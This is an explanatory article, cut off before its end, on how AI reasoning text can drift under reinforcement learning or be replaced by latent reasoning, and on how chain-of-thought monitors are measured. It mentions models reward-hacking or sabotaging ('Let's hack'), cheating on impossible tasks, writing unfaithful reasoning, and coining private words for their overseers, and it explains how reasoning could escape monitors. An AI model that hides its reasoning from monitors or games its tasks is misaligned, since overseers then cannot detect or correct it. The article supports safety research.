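# Two ways AI models lose readable reasoning: drifting text and latent architectures

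## What is readable reasoning, and what are the two ways of losing it?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this written work the chain of thought. Most of it is in ordinary language, so a person can follow it. A second model, called a monitor, can also read it and flag signs of cheating, sabotage or deceit, and AI companies already run such monitors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, cites models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their reasoning when they misbehaved.

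In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected agents to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, so that an overseer could watch only their behaviour. The field got readable reasoning more or less by luck, and could lose it in two main ways. Under reinforcement learning (training by reward), the text can drift, becoming clipped, odd or garbled while the model still depends on it. Or engineers can adopt an architecture in which the model reasons in its internal vectors without turning that reasoning into text, which researchers call latent reasoning. Telling the two apart requires a rough understanding of how a model works.

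### Tokens, layers and forward passes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 262,144 of them, according to the specification used in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026). The model turns each input token into a vector of 1,152 numbers and passes the vectors through 26 layers in sequence. In each layer, an attention step mixes into each vector some information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state.

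A forward pass is one trip from the bottom of the stack to the top. At the top, the model converts the hidden state of the last position into a probability for every token on its list, picks a token, and adds it to the text. Then it runs another forward pass on the longer text. Nearly all leading AI systems use this design, which is called the transformer.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through the text

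Suppose a useful intermediate result first appears at layer 20, while the model is working on the hundredth token. Layers 21 to 26 can use it immediately, and also at later positions, because attention gives them access to earlier positions. Layers 1 to 20 cannot use it at any position, because no connection carries a hidden state down to a lower layer. The model feeds only the token it picks back into the first layer.

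So between one token and the next, a chain of steps that each depend on the one before can be at most 26 layers long. A longer text lets the model do more in parallel but doesn't lengthen that chain. If a problem needs a longer chain, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as working memory for this reason, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalize the argument mathematically as "opaque serial depth".

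Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, offer a picture of the same situation. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds something wipes your memory, and in each interval you may read the board and add one word. You could still solve a long problem, provided the board holds whatever you need to carry on. (Real systems also keep a cache of values from earlier tokens, but only to save time: the model could recompute everything in it from the tokens.)

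The argument shows only that you must write something on the whiteboard, not that a visitor could understand it. You might use abbreviations or a private code, and do several sums in your head before writing down one result. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes each term of a well-known number sequence (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42) from the terms before it. A second program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would work just as well, but its record would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52.

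### Why the text means what it appears to mean

Pretraining is the usual explanation for why models don't write in private codes, since the architecture doesn't explain it. Before any training in reasoning, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing. To predict what people write after "therefore" or "carry the two", it has to use those words roughly as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this use carries over when the model writes for itself. Like Korbak and colleagues, they call the result a natural-language prior.

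Korbak and colleagues combine the two reasons into the "externalized reasoning property", which holds that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand that chain of thought. The need for working memory follows from the transformer's architecture, but the readability comes from training, and more training can change it. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do it. Models often write out reasoning even when they could do the task without it, which helps with monitoring, but nothing guarantees that they will keep doing so.

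### What each route takes away

Drift undermines the second reason. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for a correct final result, whatever text led to it. Earlier training methods relied almost entirely on text that people had written or judged, so nearly all the pressure on a model's language came from human readers. Outcome rewards don't apply that pressure. If shorthand or odd word use helps the model reach the right answer, training reinforces it. The architecture hasn't changed, so the model still has to pass its long reasoning through tokens, but those tokens may lose their ordinary meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, writing in March 2026, judged that reasoning training still shaped the text of current models much less than pretraining did, and that scaling it up substantially could change this. Korbak says in his talk that models already use words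 in idiosyncratic ways, and that it is unclear how much this hinders monitoring.

Latent architectures remove the first reason by feeding hidden states back to the bottom of the stack, so the model can carry out a long chain of steps without choosing a token in between. Engineers want this because the model discards nearly all the information in a hidden state whenever it writes a token. The hidden state holds about 18,000 bits (1,152 numbers at 16 bits each), while a choice among 262,144 tokens carries at most 18. Pretraining taught the model to use words as people do, but hidden states are not words, so pretraining doesn't help the reader much here.

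The two losses would also look different to a reader. A reader can usually see when text has become garbled, but a model that reasons in its hidden states might still write clean English that has little to do with how it got its answer, or write nothing before the answer.

Korbak and colleagues list these threats separately, as two of four. The first on their list is drift from legible text under scaled-up reinforcement learning, and the last is novel architectures, which Korbak calls "probably most worrying" in the talk. The other two involve pressure on what the text says. Developers may reward or penalise the chain of thought directly, for instance for being short or inoffensive. They may also put pressure on it indirectly, because training the final answers to please readers changes the weights that produce the reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought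 Monitoring* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model that puts no reasoning into words from one that encodes its reasoning within the text.

People blur this distinction in conversation, partly because they use the word "neuralese" in different ways. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that some people use it for indefinitely long chains of recurrent activations and others for an alien language written in tokens. The confusion matters when a company has to respond to concerns about a particular model. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who responded to concerns about the architecture of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, by saying that the depth of the model's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, it counts against a large move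 into latent reasoning, but it isn't evidence about whether the text has drifted.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable, load-bearing

"Readable" covers several properties, and a piece of reasoning can have some without the others. In an invented example, a model has to choose a supplier for 340 boxes of gloves. Supplier A charges 1.20 a box plus 45 for delivery, and supplier B charges 1.35 a box with free delivery. The request includes a passing remark that the purchasing manager used to work for B. The model writes that A comes to 453 and B to 459, that the difference is small, and that B is probably more dependable, then recommends B. Without the remark about the manager, it would have recommended A.

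This text is *legible* because anyone can follow it. It isn't *faithful*, because a faithful text reflects the computation that produced the answer, and this one leaves out the remark about the manager, which changed the choice. Whether it is *monitorable* depends on what the monitor checks for. A monitor that checks for overspending will see that the model passed over the cheaper offer, but one that checks for favouritism will find no sign of it in the text. To test whether the sums were *load-bearing*, someone could change B's total from 459 to 859 and let the model carry on from there. If it switches to A, it was using the number, but if it still recommends B because "the difference is small", the sums didn't affect its answer.

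Legibility is the easiest of these to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) used a language model to grade the legibility of reasoning from 0 (gibberish or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). It graded coverage separately, meaning whether the text contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer. Five models from 2025 scored between 97 and almost 100 per cent for legibility on hard questions that they had answered correctly, and between 95 and 99 per cent for coverage. Drift should lower legibility scores, and reasoning that moves into hidden states should lower coverage scores. But a high coverage score only means that the written steps are enough to reach the answer, and the model may have reached it some other way.

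*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without being monitorable, and the reverse. In one experiment, models looked for security flaws in code. Removing an internal direction associated with the written step that names the flaw changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is borderline evidence that the written step matched something real inside the model. Yet a jury of three language models, which saw the code, the reasoning and the correct answer, graded the analyses less accurately than a rule that labelled every one of them correct (42 against 53 per cent for one model). In the other experiment, a monitor could tell which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, but seven analyses of the model's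 internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. This second result is weaker because a rule that looked only at the final answers did as well as the monitor.

The best evidence that text can be load-bearing comes from experiments like the altered glove bill. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in a correct chain of thought, cut off the rest, and made the model continue. On school arithmetic problems, Gemma-2-9B followed the corrupted step to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, and mostly it continued as if the error weren't there. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, the figure was 40.9 per cent. The two sets received different kinds of corruption, so Jia and Mu also ran a matched comparison, in which difficulty accounted for nearly all of the explained difference. Text matters more when the task is hard, as the bottleneck argument predicts. For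 a model trained for reasoning, the rate varied much less with difficulty, because the model more often resisted the planted error. A model that notices and fixes an error is also using the text, so a low rate on this test doesn't prove that the text is unused.

### Readable text that fails anyway

A monitor can fail in ways other than drift and latent reasoning. On an easy task, an ordinary transformer can settle on its answer in a single forward pass and write a justification afterwards. Korbak and colleagues expect this to happen on more tasks as models become capable of more complex reasoning in their activations, even without a new architecture. Pressure to make reasoning look good, the subject of their two middle threats, can also remove the incriminating part of the reasoning while leaving the English clear.

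A model's written reasoning may not show which facts influenced its answer, even when the model needs to write in order to answer correctly. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with Qwen3-8B on a thyroid diagnosis task. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without writing first. Then they deleted single facts about the patient from the prompt and sampled a thousand or more chains of thought with and without each fact. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and a note about a thyroxine query influenced at least 24 per cent. The written reasoning almost never gave either as a reason.

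Most of the influence of these facts worked through the chain of thought, changing the reasoning without showing up in it. When Bürger and colleagues inserted the facts only at the point where the model had settled on an answer, they got about 7 and 14 per cent of the full effect. The models were small (at most 31 billion parameters across the whole study) and had no reason to conceal anything, so the experiment is weak evidence about deliberate concealment. Bürger and colleagues suspect, but have not yet tested, that the text does become dependable once a model must spend many consecutive forward passes on what the monitor is looking for.

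## How does reinforcement learning make written reasoning harder to read?

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same problem several times, and a program checks only the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts, and any change in the language of its reasoning is a by-product. Developers use the method mostly for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

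### What the reward formula leaves out

Call the question x, the reasoning text z and the correct answer y. The model writes some text z and then gives an answer that depends on both the question and the text. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, the expected reward on a question is simply the chance of a correct answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write that chance as a sum over every text the model might produce:

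P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), summed over all z

Here P(z | x) is how often the model writes the text z, and P(y | x, z) is how often the correct answer follows it. A text raises the reward if the correct answer tends to follow it. The formula doesn't otherwise depend on how well the text is written.

Suppose a model reasons in plain English, and someone permutes its vocabulary. It now writes "lamp" for "therefore", "river" for "seven", and so on for every word, and it reads the words in their new senses too. Each English text z has a scrambled counterpart. The new model writes the counterpart as often as the old one wrote z, and the correct answer follows it as often as it followed z. Every term of the sum keeps its value, so the two models earn the same reward, though nobody can read the second model's reasoning. Moving from English to the scramble doesn't increase the reward either,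 so the formula allows drift but doesn't cause it.

Sullivan and Koller prove a general version of this. They measure drift as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between what people would write in answer to a question and what the model writes. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and here it is large when the model gives very little probability to the reasoning and answers that people would produce. Their first theorem is that, from any starting model, there are training runs in which the reward never falls and drift grows without limit.

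Their second theorem shows that drift is limited in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed collection of worked examples. The penalty on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. If the model had almost stopped producing text like the examples, the penalty would be enormous, and training would reduce it by making that text more likely. If the examples are written oddly, the model will pick up the oddness, but only to a fixed degree.

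The third theorem is that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers can't improve monitorability at the frontier without harming performance. That goes further than the proof supports, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose people get a question right 70 per cent of the time, and a model copies their reasoning word for word but answers correctly 99 per cent of the time. Its drift is 0.78. At 99.99 per cent accuracy, the drift is 2.15, and it keeps growing as the errors vanish, even though the reasoning text has not changed.

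Sullivan and Koller concede that the change can come entirely from the answers, but argue that a model which writes people's mistaken reasoning and then answers correctly must be reading the text in a new sense. This argument is fair for a model that keeps the mistaken reasoning. But a model could instead write sound reasoning, in ordinary English, that few people would have thought of. This also counts as drift, because the measure tracks how unusual a text is, not how hard it is to follow. They also leave open how much drift a useful gain in reward requires in practice, which is what a developer would most want to know.

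### What a penalty for leaving the starting distribution does

Many developers add a second term to the objective:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(model, reference)

The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning. This KL term compares each text's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, taken over texts the trained model writes. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

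With this term in place, the scrambled model scores lower than the English one, because the reference model gives "lamp" almost no probability where "therefore" would normally appear. The penalty therefore keeps the language stable to some extent, but it only penalizes improbable text, and obscure text can still be probable. For example, a familiar word used in a new sense, in an otherwise normal sentence, incurs almost no penalty. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* points to this gap and warns that the penalty could inadvertently make hidden codes within conventional language more likely.

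The strength also matters. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper in which the Chinese company described its first widely used reasoning models, set β to 0.001. In the plain formula above, at that setting, one extra percentage point of accuracy pays for 10 units of divergence. A word that goes from one chance in a thousand to near certainty uses up about 7 of them. (DeepSeek rescaled its rewards, so the real exchange rate was different, but the penalty was light.)

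DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Over the 10,400-step run, this reset the penalty's starting point about 25 times, each time to the language the model was then using. A penalty that is reset this way slows drift but does not limit how far the language can drift in total.

The *Roadmap* describes another pressure against this drift. Models have to write final answers that people can understand, so they can't give up human language altogether, and keeping a second language just for reasoning would be inefficient. This pressure is weakest on the tasks where outcome-based training is most common. When the final answer is a number in a box, as in DeepSeek's mathematics problems, a model needs very little English to earn the reward.

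### Where the push comes from

If the formula is neutral, something else must be changing the language, and it may be chance. DeepSeek's training method samples 16 attempts at each question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score. If an odd word happens to appear in three of the correct attempts and one of the wrong ones, training makes that word more likely, even if it didn't help the model reach the answer.

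Over many questions, such accidents should cancel on average if the word has no effect on the answer. But they won't cancel exactly, and without a reward for clarity, little restores the word's normal use. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of OpenAI's own models by Guan, Wang and colleagues, lists this kind of noise among the ways language could slowly drift. The resulting changes in vocabulary would serve no particular purpose, though later training could still put such a word to use once it had become common.

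Pressure on length works differently because it pushes consistently toward shorter text. Long reasoning is expensive, so developers reward models for keeping it short. Even without that reward, a model has to fit its reasoning within a maximum length. Guan and colleagues point out that natural language is not maximally compressed, so one might expect training to produce something denser than English.

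Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three ways of applying this pressure on small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters). In the simplest, they cut every attempt off at a fixed length and rewarded it only if the answer was correct within the limit. This puts no pressure on texts that are already short. In another, they told the model how many tokens to use and subtracted a penalty for missing the target in either direction:

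reward = correctness − α × |target length − actual length|

The third method compares attempts with one another. The shortest in a group gets a length score of +0.5, the longest gets −0.5, and the rest fall in between. Three correct attempts of 400, 1,000 and 1,600 tokens would score +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Wrong answers never get a positive length score, so the model doesn't earn a bonus for short, wrong guesses. The method keeps favoring shorter texts however short they have become, because the longest attempt in a group always gets the lowest length score.

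Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested how shortening a model's reasoning affects a reader's understanding. They asked other models to predict how the trained model would answer a related question, with and without seeing its reasoning, and measured how much of the gap to perfect prediction the reasoning closed. For example, if accuracy rises from 60 per cent without the reasoning to 72 per cent with it, the reasoning has closed 30 per cent of the gap. This figure fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and method. On Olmo3-7B, setting a target length shortened the reasoning by about 70 per cent and lowered the figure from 38.4 to around 21 per cent.

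Most of the loss came from the trained models becoming less consistent, and only part came from information missing from the text. The models gave different answers to the same question on different attempts, which no explanation can make predictable. The original Olmo3-7B, for example, judged diabetes almost entirely by a patient's glucose level and wrote that it did so. After training with a target length, it still wrote in readable text that glucose in the prediabetic range was the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level.

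In a second test, a monitor had to detect from the reasoning alone whether a user's views or a misleading hint had swayed the answer. Its performance mostly held up, dropping only under very heavy compression. A sentence admitting that the user's opinion mattered is short, so a model can keep it while cutting much else. One of the methods shortened Qwen3-8B's text by 65 per cent while making its answers slightly easier to predict. These experiments are evidence against the idea that a length penalty quickly produces a private code. But they don't measure legibility directly and involved only 2,223 training problems, so they are limited evidence about the effects of years of length pressure at a large company.

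Sullivan and Koller propose novelty as a further cause. When a model can already solve a kind of problem some of the time, reinforcement learning mainly makes it do so more reliably, and its existing language is good enough. When the base model can't solve the problem, training has to find new behaviour, and they argue that new language arises as a side effect of that search. In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than supervised training in exactly these cases. One example comes from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model they trained on school arithmetic. Its reasoning confused the cost of a dog, which the problem never stated, with the cost of grooming it.

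They also found that separate runs from the same model, on the same data, developed different habits of language. Chance could explain these differences, which would make monitoring harder because a monitor that had learned to read one model's language might have to start again with the next. If novelty is the main cause, the problem will be worst on frontier tasks, where developers most want new behaviour. The experiments are small, though, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to models with much more pretraining.

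### What researchers have found in larger models

The first well-documented case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it from a base model by reinforcement learning, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and the placement of the reasoning between two markers. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. Pressure to keep the reasoning short is an unlikely explanation, because the reasoning grew steadily longer during training.

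For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company started from a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. That reward slightly lowered performance. The drop is weak evidence that switching languages had helped the model, because adding any second goal to training may well lower performance slightly. Mixing languages is also not necessarily drift. DeepSeek attributes it to a base model trained on several languages, and Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people also mix languages. A reader who knows both languages may still understand all of the reasoning.

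In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning that went into the company's o3 model, before any safety training. They used five test scenarios from earlier research on deceptive behaviour. Early in the run, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more often to mean something outside the scenario's story, such as whoever or whatever might be grading or overseeing it.

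Reinforcement learning can change what a model means by ordinary words. In an invented example, a model given a scenario about falsifying a log writes that "the aggregator may notice". A reader could easily take "aggregator" to mean software that collects logs, even if the model means something else. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that such terms were difficult to identify and took extensive manual review. They contrast them with words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear in degenerate stretches of reasoning and which a reader notices immediately. The KL penalty is poorly suited to preventing this shift in meaning, and an automated legibility score might well miss it.

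Something similar happened with a proper name. METR, which evaluates frontier models, noted that GPT-5's reasoning sometimes correctly stated that it was being evaluated but wrongly named other organisations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research, as the tester. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluations. In the five scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". A reader can work out roughly what the word means, but can't tell whether the model misidentified the tester or used the name as a common noun.

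Sullivan and Koller reproduce a more extreme passage from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which the line "Ear illusions." appears among fragments of punctuation, shortly before "Now final code steps:". They also describe a milder problem that has reached users. People have begun to share tools that translate the jargon of Anthropic's Claude models into English, turning "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge". The original sentence is annoying to read, but a programmer can follow it.

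Writing in October 2026, Sullivan and Koller describe drift in frontier models as increasing. Their evidence is a collection of examples, including passages that other researchers found. The examples show that drift happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens or whether it is getting worse, since people publish the strangest passages they find.

### The evidence against steady drift

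Researchers who measured whole sets of responses found much less to worry about. Emmons and colleagues reported near-perfect legibility scores (section 1), but their grader was itself a language model and might have been too lenient. To check this, they deliberately damaged good reasoning. They encoded it, rewrote it in an invented language, replaced words with nonsense, and imitated the odd style that earlier researchers had reported. The legibility scores of the damaged texts fell to between 0 and 50 per cent.

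None of the real responses scored below the middle of the scale. The grader took marks off for circular or convoluted reasoning and found no unusual encodings. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese but still scored above 99 per cent.

There are two reasons for caution. Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers, because a confused model may write badly for reasons unrelated to hiding or compressing anything. This suits their purpose, but it excludes the responses in which degenerate text may be most common. They also needed access to the full internal reasoning, so they could not include o3, the model with the best-documented odd vocabulary.

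Guan and colleagues had inside access to OpenAI's models and tracked monitorability during training. Their suite has 13 evaluations, made up of 24 test environments according to OpenAI's announcement. Some add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell that it changed the answer. Others set impossible programming tasks, where passing the tests proves that the model cheated, and check whether the monitor can predict the cheating. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 95 per cent scores 0.855, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

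They applied the suite to early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at successive points in reinforcement learning. In both runs, average monitorability rose considerably at first and then stayed mostly level, though it fell notably for GPT-5.1 Codex Max in the middle of training. These changes largely followed how much reasoning the model wrote, since longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

For o3, scores did fall on three of the more artificial evaluations. In two of them, this was probably because the model had started writing less. In the third, the behaviour being tested had almost disappeared, which made the score noisy. Guan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at the scale OpenAI had reached, but they stress that this conclusion is based on two runs.

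An early rise makes sense because training favours reasoning that helps to solve the problem. As long as nobody penalises particular content, the model has no incentive to leave relevant things out. If thinking about the hint helps it get the answer, training may lead it to write more about the hint. This effect helps monitoring, and accounts of drift tend to omit it.

However, a high monitorability score doesn't guarantee that a person can read the reasoning. Guan and colleagues argue that their scores account for odd language, because the score would drop if strange words hid something the monitor needed. That holds only for the monitor they used, GPT-5 Thinking, which comes from the same company and may use language in similar ways to the other models. They note this possibility as a limitation. GPT-5 might understand a word like "watchers" that could mislead a person.

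On the tests that didn't require tools, o3 was easier to monitor than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the lowest monitorability of the models in the comparison. So a model with a peculiar vocabulary can be easier to monitor than another company's model, at least when the same company made both the model and the monitor.

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. But in experiments by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, losses in monitorability were more closely related to how much training had shortened a model's text than to the text's absolute length. One model could write more than another and still be much harder to monitor, which a developer who tracks only the average number of tokens could miss.

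In a post about whether models can deliberately reshape their reasoning, OpenAI describes the reasoning of its more recent models as generally interpretable and easy to monitor today. The company was summarizing its own models and gave no legibility score. From the evidence on models up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it seems most likely that odd language is fairly common in some models but seldom removes what a capable monitor needs, which would explain both the measurements and the striking examples. This may not hold for much larger training runs, and Guan and colleagues say that in principle we should expect training to teach models to compress their reasoning.

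### Does the garbled text do any work?

How much drift matters depends partly on whether the model uses the strange passages to reach its answer. If it does, a reader who can't understand them misses part of the reasoning. Otherwise, the reader can skip them and still follow the reasoning in English.

The most direct evidence comes from Jose (2025). According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, the study found that frontier reasoning models sometimes produced apparently nonsensical passages within otherwise valid reasoning, and that removing these passages considerably harmed performance. Sullivan and Koller infer that the text was useful to the model and therefore, in some sense, legible to it.

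That inference leaves out some possibilities. People who discuss these passages consider at least three explanations. The passages could be a private shorthand, in which odd words have definite meanings. They could be a side effect of training that the model has learned to work around. Or they could be filler that gives the model more computation, since every extra token adds another position at which the model runs its layers, whatever the token is.

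Filler tokens support only a limited kind of computation. Levy and colleagues describe reasoning tokens as carrying a computation's state from one step to the next, and pure filler carries hardly any state. Filler gives the model more room for parallel work, but the model can extend the chain of dependent steps described in section 1 only if its choice of tokens conveys information.

The three explanations predict different results if someone edits the strange passages and lets the model continue:

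| Explanation | Delete the passage | Replace it with other nonsense of equal length | Replace it with a plain-English translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
| Side effect of training | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
| Filler that buys computation | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds, if the length is similar |

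Deleting the strange passages can't by itself show whether they are shorthand or filler. In every row, deletion also makes the model continue from text it would not have written, and that unfamiliarity may lower its accuracy even if the passages carried no information. A drop in accuracy is therefore evidence that the model doesn't ignore the passages, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, and it doesn't show that they form a code.

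Separate evidence suggests that models can handle text people can't. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who used prompts alone to compress passages into a form that people could not read, with little loss for the language model reading them. Models can therefore use a shorthand before any drift occurs. The changed meanings of "watchers" and "aggregator" are further evidence, since a word that increasingly refers to one kind of thing has meaning. But a new sense for an existing word is closer to workplace slang than to a new language, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya could work out the new meanings by reading enough examples.

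Other evidence favours the more mundane explanations. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined whether outcome rewards make a model's answer depend on its reasoning text. They trained small models, mainly Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle tasks. To measure dependence on the text, they cut the reasoning off after each token in turn, made the model answer immediately, and compared its probability for the final answer with the probability after the full text. If the two probabilities are nearly equal at every point, the model had effectively decided on its answer before it began to write.

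Dependence on the text fell during training in 19 of the 40 tasks. In 18 tasks it ended close to zero. In a second test, the answer was removed from the reasoning and another model tried to work it out, once with the question in view and once without. If the two results agree, the reasoning was clear enough to understand without the question. This measure of clarity fell in 17 tasks. On a matrix puzzle, for instance, the model's accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

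Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On the tasks where the text had ended up both unused and unclear, this worked about as well or better. So outcome-based training can leave a model writing text that has no bearing on its answers, and nothing in that training keeps such text readable. The exceptions were the tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 points, where both measures reliably improved. This agrees with Jia and Mu's finding in section 1 that models rely on their text more when the task is hard. Yu and colleagues studied whole reasoning texts from small models, so their result doesn't establish what a strange passage does in a frontier model working on a hard task.

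Guan and colleagues trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini and directly rewarded it for reasoning from which its next actions would be hard to predict. The model mostly responded by writing far less. Monitorability kept falling after the length had settled, and the reasoning came to consist of single filler words such as "Weasel". Guan and colleagues think these words are unlikely to be a hidden code, though they can't rule it out. They didn't test a range of settings, so this is a single observation from one run, but it suggests that a model learns to write less more easily than it learns to write in a hidden code.

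Much of the degenerate text seems to be a side effect of training, and the shifted vocabulary seems to be shorthand. Deletion experiments don't rule out that some passages contribute to the model's reasoning, and researchers would need the replacement tests in the table to find out how many do. This may also change as training continues, because a meaningless habit can acquire a function once the model writes it often enough.

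An example from Guan and colleagues shows how hard it can be to classify a single case. They chose math problems for which experts had listed the possible approaches, so a correct answer almost certainly meant the model had used one of a few known theorems. In one sample, the model answered correctly and its text seemed to use the Chinese remainder theorem, but only vaguely and in confusing language. The model might have written the missing steps in a form the monitor couldn't follow, or carried them out inside its forward passes without writing them.

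## How do models reason without writing anything down?

Two kinds of design let a model take more sequential steps between tokens than it has layers. In a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of a token, so these hidden states replace the reasoning text. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. It still writes its reasoning, but it may need less text because it can do more work before each token.

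### Feeding the hidden state back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known continuous method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"). Suppose a model has processed the text up to position t, where its final hidden state is hₜ. It then needs an input for the next position:

written reasoning: next input = e(x), for a token x drawn from softmax(W × hₜ)

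Coconut: next input = hₜ

Here softmax(W × hₜ) gives the model's probability for each token, and e(x) is the input vector for the token x. One marker switches the model into latent mode and another switches it back to text. Hao and colleagues tried training a classifier to decide when to switch back, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well, so they mostly used that.

The hard part is training, because nobody knows what the right hidden states look like. When Hao and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small model from 2019, six continuous thoughts and trained it only on questions and answers, it solved 14.4 per cent of a set of school arithmetic problems. A version that answered immediately solved 16.5 per cent. So they started from written solutions and removed them one step at a time. One problem asks what John pays per year if he has his grass cut from 4 inches to 2 whenever it reaches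 4, it grows half an inch a month, and each cut costs $100. Training on this problem runs as follows:

| Stage | What comes between the question and the answer, 300 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 1 | two vectors; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 2 | four vectors; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| 3 | six vectors; 100 × 3 = 300 |
| Final | six vectors |

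At every stage, training penalizes only errors in the remaining text. The first two vectors only have to make that text easier to predict, so they may encode something quite different from "4 − 2 = 2", the step they replaced.

With this schedule, GPT-2 scored 34.1 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for a version that wrote out its steps. Coconut did much better on ProsQA, scoring 97.0 per cent against 77.5 per cent for written reasoning. ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles about invented categories ("Every shumpus is a rempus"), in which the model has to find a path from one category to another.

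Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result as a kind of search. When GPT-2 reasoned in writing, it had to name one category at each step, and it often chose one that led to a dead end. A vector can represent several options at once. In one puzzle, they made the model switch to words after a single thought, and the most likely next category had a probability of only 0.33. When it switched after two thoughts, it gave a probability of 0.87 to a category on a different branch. They compare this to breadth-first search, in which a program explores all branches one level at a time.

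The paper's control experiments make this explanation less convincing. On ProsQA, a model that went through the same staged training without continuous thoughts scored 95.5 per cent, and one with meaningless pause tokens in their place scored 96.6. So the gain over written reasoning on ProsQA came almost entirely from the training schedule. The arithmetic results are better evidence that continuous thoughts help, since the same two controls scored 21.6 and 24.1 per cent, well below Coconut's 34.1.

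### Two improvements to the training

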